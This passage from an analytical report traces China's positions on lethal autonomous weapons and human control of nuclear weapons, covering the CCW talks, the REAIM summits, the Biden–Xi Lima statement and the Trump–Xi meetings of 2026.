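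In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, China said it wanted the GGE to achieve "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper covers the whole convention and has more on Chinese help with clearing landmines than on LAWS. China recalled its 2021 position paper but mentioned neither a treaty on LAWS nor the five characteristics. In a paper this general, the omission does not show that China had abandoned them.

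### The 2026 talks

The GGE met twice more before its mandate ended. In March, delegations worked through the rolling text (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, cut a paragraph because some delegations objected that the word "shall" implied a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut. The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day, so China accepted it or at least did not block it.

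The report's elements include a characterization of LAWS, a requirement of human judgment and control, and measures on risk and accountability. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded during the session how the group understood one part of the characterization. If soldiers choose a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack, it can still count as LAWS. On this reading, a munition programmed to destroy any tank it finds, and nothing else, would seem to qualify even if it cannot learn, although China's 2018 definition would have excluded it.

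This is the best evidence that China has changed its position, though the concession is limited. Describing a weapon as LAWS does not ban it, and the group presented its elements "without prejudice" to later discussions. China could accept a broad description of LAWS and still insist that only weapons with all five characteristics deserve a ban.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. China welcomed the GGE's report and supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the convention. It hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a mutually acceptable mandate for the next stage, but did not commit itself to negotiating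 a treaty once the mandate was agreed.

In October Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, repeated that weapons "must remain under human control", as reported in China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Sun also called for "differentiated regulation", which recalls the tiered rules China proposed in 2021 and 2022.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States resisted. Over the final night, supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later offered simply to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument,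 including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 on Saturday morning.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date and notes that states did not commit themselves to binding rules. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to big arms producers "like the US and Russia", a phrase that could include others. None of the three reports identifies China as an obstacle, but this is weak evidence that China wanted a stronger text, because a government that expects others to block a treaty has little need to oppose it openly.

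The result suits China's declared policy. The talks remain in the CCW, any agreement needs China's consent, and states have not decided whether an agreement would be binding. But China's argument for waiting is weaker than it was in October 2025. China had asked states to agree on a characterization of LAWS and on the scope of the rules before negotiating a treaty, and in September 2026 the GGE agreed on a characterization. The scope is still in dispute, and China can again propose limiting any prohibition to systems with its five characteristics.

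## The REAIM summits and human control of nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2026

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, but armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan attacks and warn of incoming missiles. Since 2023 governments have discussed these wider uses at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produces a non-binding document that governments can choose to endorse, so China lacks the veto it has in the CCW. China endorsed the first document and did not endorse the next two. But two months after it declined the second, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

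### Three summits, three documents

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and produced a mild "Call to Action". The call stressed that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law, with safeguards and human oversight, and it invited states to write national strategies. It did not propose any bans or mention nuclear weapons. China and the United States both endorsed it.

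At the same summit, the United States launched its own document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have since joined it, but China has not. The first version asked states to keep human control over actions connected with the use of nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence from the revised version of November 2023.

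The language on human control of nuclear weapons reappeared almost word for word as one clause of the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint has about 20 paragraphs and is more specific than the Call to Action. Its endorsers agreed on the need for legal reviews, testing, training and human judgment over the use of force, and on keeping AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. About 30 of the governments at the summit, including China's, did not endorse the Blueprint.

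The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the summit's outcome, "Pathways to Action", with the five core recommendations of an expert commission that the REAIM process had set up. Governments took up two of them, which called for grounding military AI in ethics and international law and for national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three, which called for a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

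| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments attending | About 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| Endorsements | More than 50 | More than 60 | 45 |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | One clause | Not mentioned |

The last endorsement figure comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RSIS had counted 40 three weeks after the summit, so a few governments joined late. RSIS links the fall in support to worse US relations with China and Europe. It rejects the idea that a rival UN process drew countries away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

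### Why China stayed out in Seoul

Some newspaper headlines about the Seoul result misleadingly said that China had refused to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The Blueprint did not ban anything, and only part of one paragraph dealt with nuclear weapons. A government could have declined it over any of the other paragraphs, or because of who was promoting it.

Chinese officials did not give a reason. Asked about the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation and that it had explained China's principles on governing AI. Mao cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023, and said that China would remain open and constructive. She did not object to any clause, including the nuclear one.

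Everything beyond that is inference. The nuclear clause may have been an obstacle, but it is unlikely to have been the only one. China has long resisted discussing its nuclear forces while its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and the clause's wording was recognizably American. But China accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima two months later, and it did not endorse the A Coruña document even though governments had left nuclear weapons out of it. Neither fact is conclusive, because the Lima sentence was narrower and much else had changed by 2026.

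Another possibility is that China prefers to work through the United Nations. In December 2024, three months after turning down the Dutch and South Korean Blueprint, China voted for General Assembly resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which the same two governments had sponsored. But the resolution was less demanding of states, which may have mattered as much as the venue. A preference for the UN also cannot explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. Most likely, China will accept general principles outside the UN but becomes more selective once a group led by American allies starts to fill in the details.

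### The road to Lima

For some time, the United States had wanted China to pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

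Biden and Xi had meanwhile agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to a 2026 chronology from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, they discussed the technology's risks and how the world should govern it. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and a nuclear agreement of any kind looked unlikely.

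Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that their countries should address the risks of AI and improve its safety, and also "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

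Each side seems to have obtained some of the wording it wanted. The second sentence resembles what the United States had been asking for, although it is shorter. The third is closer to the wording of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which had called on countries to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

Chinese state media give the same account of the statement on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 CCTV reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had agreed to develop military AI carefully and responsibly. A television report carries less authority than a Foreign Ministry document, but the state broadcaster is very unlikely to attribute to Xi a promise he did not want to acknowledge. The report also came almost two years after the meeting, long after Biden had left office.

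Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. He thought the longer-term danger was that two major nuclear powers had been unable to agree on anything in this area. He presented the statement as a foundation for later work on nuclear risks and AI safety.

### A warning system advises and an officer decides

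The Seoul clause covers much more than the Lima sentence, in which Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments that endorsed the Blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

Suppose a country's satellites detect several flashes of heat. AI software classifies them as missile launches, estimates that the missiles will land in 12 minutes, and recommends firing back before they do. An officer with the authority to launch reads the recommendation, has no time to check it, and gives the order. Other software then assigns targets to the country's missiles and transmits the launch commands.

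Because a person made the decision, the country has kept to the Lima sentence even if the flashes were only sunlight reflecting off clouds, which set off a Soviet warning system in 1983. Under the Seoul wording, people would also have to control the software's classification, because it is an action critical to *informing* the decision. An analyst might compare the satellite images with radar before anyone woke the officer. People would also have to be involved in assigning targets and transmitting commands, which are part of *executing* the decision.

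The Seoul wording is broader than Lima's but hardly more precise, because it does not specify how much human involvement is enough. An analyst who has 20 seconds to press "confirm" is involved in some sense. Still, a government that took the Seoul wording seriously would have to look at its whole chain of warning and command, while complying with Lima requires only a person at one point in that chain.

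A recent American incident shows why the earlier steps matter. CCTV, citing a CNN report of September 2026, said that US forces at sea had prepared to board a merchant ship that an intelligence report had linked to nuclear material. At the last moment, officers looked further into the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People controlled the decision to board throughout, but they avoided the mistake because someone checked where the information came from, a step that Lima leaves out. CCTV had an obvious interest in a story that made the American military look reckless, but the lesson applies to any armed force that uses such tools, and the PLA has been trying to buy them.

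### What the Lima sentence leaves out

Biden and Xi did not define "human control" or "the decision", or specify which human must have control. Their statement would allow the decision to be made by a head of state who deliberates with advisers or by a junior officer acting on standing orders. They affirmed "the need" for human control, which means they agreed that it is desirable but did not promise to maintain it. The statement is also not a treaty, so it does not legally bind either country.

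The two governments did not provide for verification either, and it is hard to see how they could have. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but to learn whether software can launch a missile, they would have to examine a country's most secret command systems. Even then, a software update could make their findings out of date the next day. Each government therefore has to rely on the other's word.

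The omission of early warning may become more serious. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy it repeated in its arms control white paper of November 2025. A country that intends to retaliate only after absorbing an attack has some time to find out whether the attack was real. But the Pentagon has reported that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch missiles after detecting an attack and before the first warheads arrive. Its leaders would then have minutes to decide and depend far more on the warning system. China could make this change, add AI to the warning system and still keep to what Xi affirmed in Lima.

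The sentence is broader than most accounts suggest because it does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. Taken literally, it also rules out a simple automatic device that would fire a country's missiles if its leaders were killed.

China probably gave up little by agreeing to the sentence, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would take the Party's most important decision away from it. The pledge still has value, even if it forbids only what neither side wanted to do. Intentions can change, especially if one country comes to fear that a surprise attack could destroy its leadership, and Xi's public commitment gives Chinese officials something to cite against automation. The two governments could also extend the agreed wording.

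### China's statements at the United Nations

China had an early chance to extend the Lima commitment in April 2025, five months after Lima, when it responded to the request for governments' views in General Assembly resolution 79/239. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) gives China's general position on military AI but does not mention nuclear weapons.

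Much of it repeats the 2021 position paper, and the ministry still did not specify which weapons must be under human control. It added proposals that states test AI systems according to their level of risk, with stricter rules for riskier ones, and set their own laws "based on their national conditions". A country could follow all of this advice and still decide for itself what counts as human control.

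The ministry also wanted the United Nations to fulfill "its due role" and welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties". This fits the view that China objects partly to REAIM's membership and sponsors, though the ministry did not mention REAIM. The UN discussions have continued, and Resolution 80/58, adopted in 2025, scheduled three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva for June 2026.

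China was less supportive of General Assembly Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, which dealt with the risks of combining AI with nuclear command, control and communications. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. The resolution covers the warning and transmission steps that the Lima sentence omits.

The United States, which had accepted the broader wording in Seoul, did not support the resolution either, so China's position is not evidence that it wants to automate those steps. RSIS argues that nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals, and it gives the same reason for why the A Coruña document does not address the issue. This explanation is persuasive for the resolution but less so for A Coruña, because the American endorsement in Seoul shows that at least one nuclear-armed state could accept a non-binding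 clause.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Xi met President Donald Trump three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. When they met in Washington in September, the White House said the talks would begin by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

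Unlike the Lima sentence, such a channel could help during an incident. If a Chinese drone behaved strangely near an American ship, Chinese officials could call to explain that its software had failed, before the United States treated it as an attack. This would work only if the channel covered military incidents and someone answered the call. Chinese officials have sometimes left American calls unanswered in past crises.

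According to the Chinese readout of the September talks, published by Xinhua, Xi called for humanity to keep control of AI and for both countries to prevent its misuse. He did not single out military uses or nuclear weapons.

The day after the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

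If the rule required people to take part in every military decision, a drone could not choose its own target, and China would have accepted a stricter rule than any it has proposed in Geneva. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, a commander could order an attack on an enemy fleet and leave every later choice to the swarm, and few armed forces would want a weaker limit than that.

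The Chinese accounts do not mention such an agreement, so they do not resolve the matter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A longer Chinese version on PLA Daily's website has the same sentence about AI and does not mention military decisions. It lists "super intelligence" among the areas in which Trump wanted more cooperation, and says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

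Xi's sentence is general enough to include what Bessent described, and the leaders may have said more in private than China published. But China did publish its agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, so the omission here is a reason for caution about Bessent's account. Bessent was also describing the agreement as one of the main achievements of his own president's trip. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so he is unlikely to have just accepted a strict rule for the American military.

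China has so far publicly confirmed only the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and a general wish that AI stay under human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put Bessent's version in writing.
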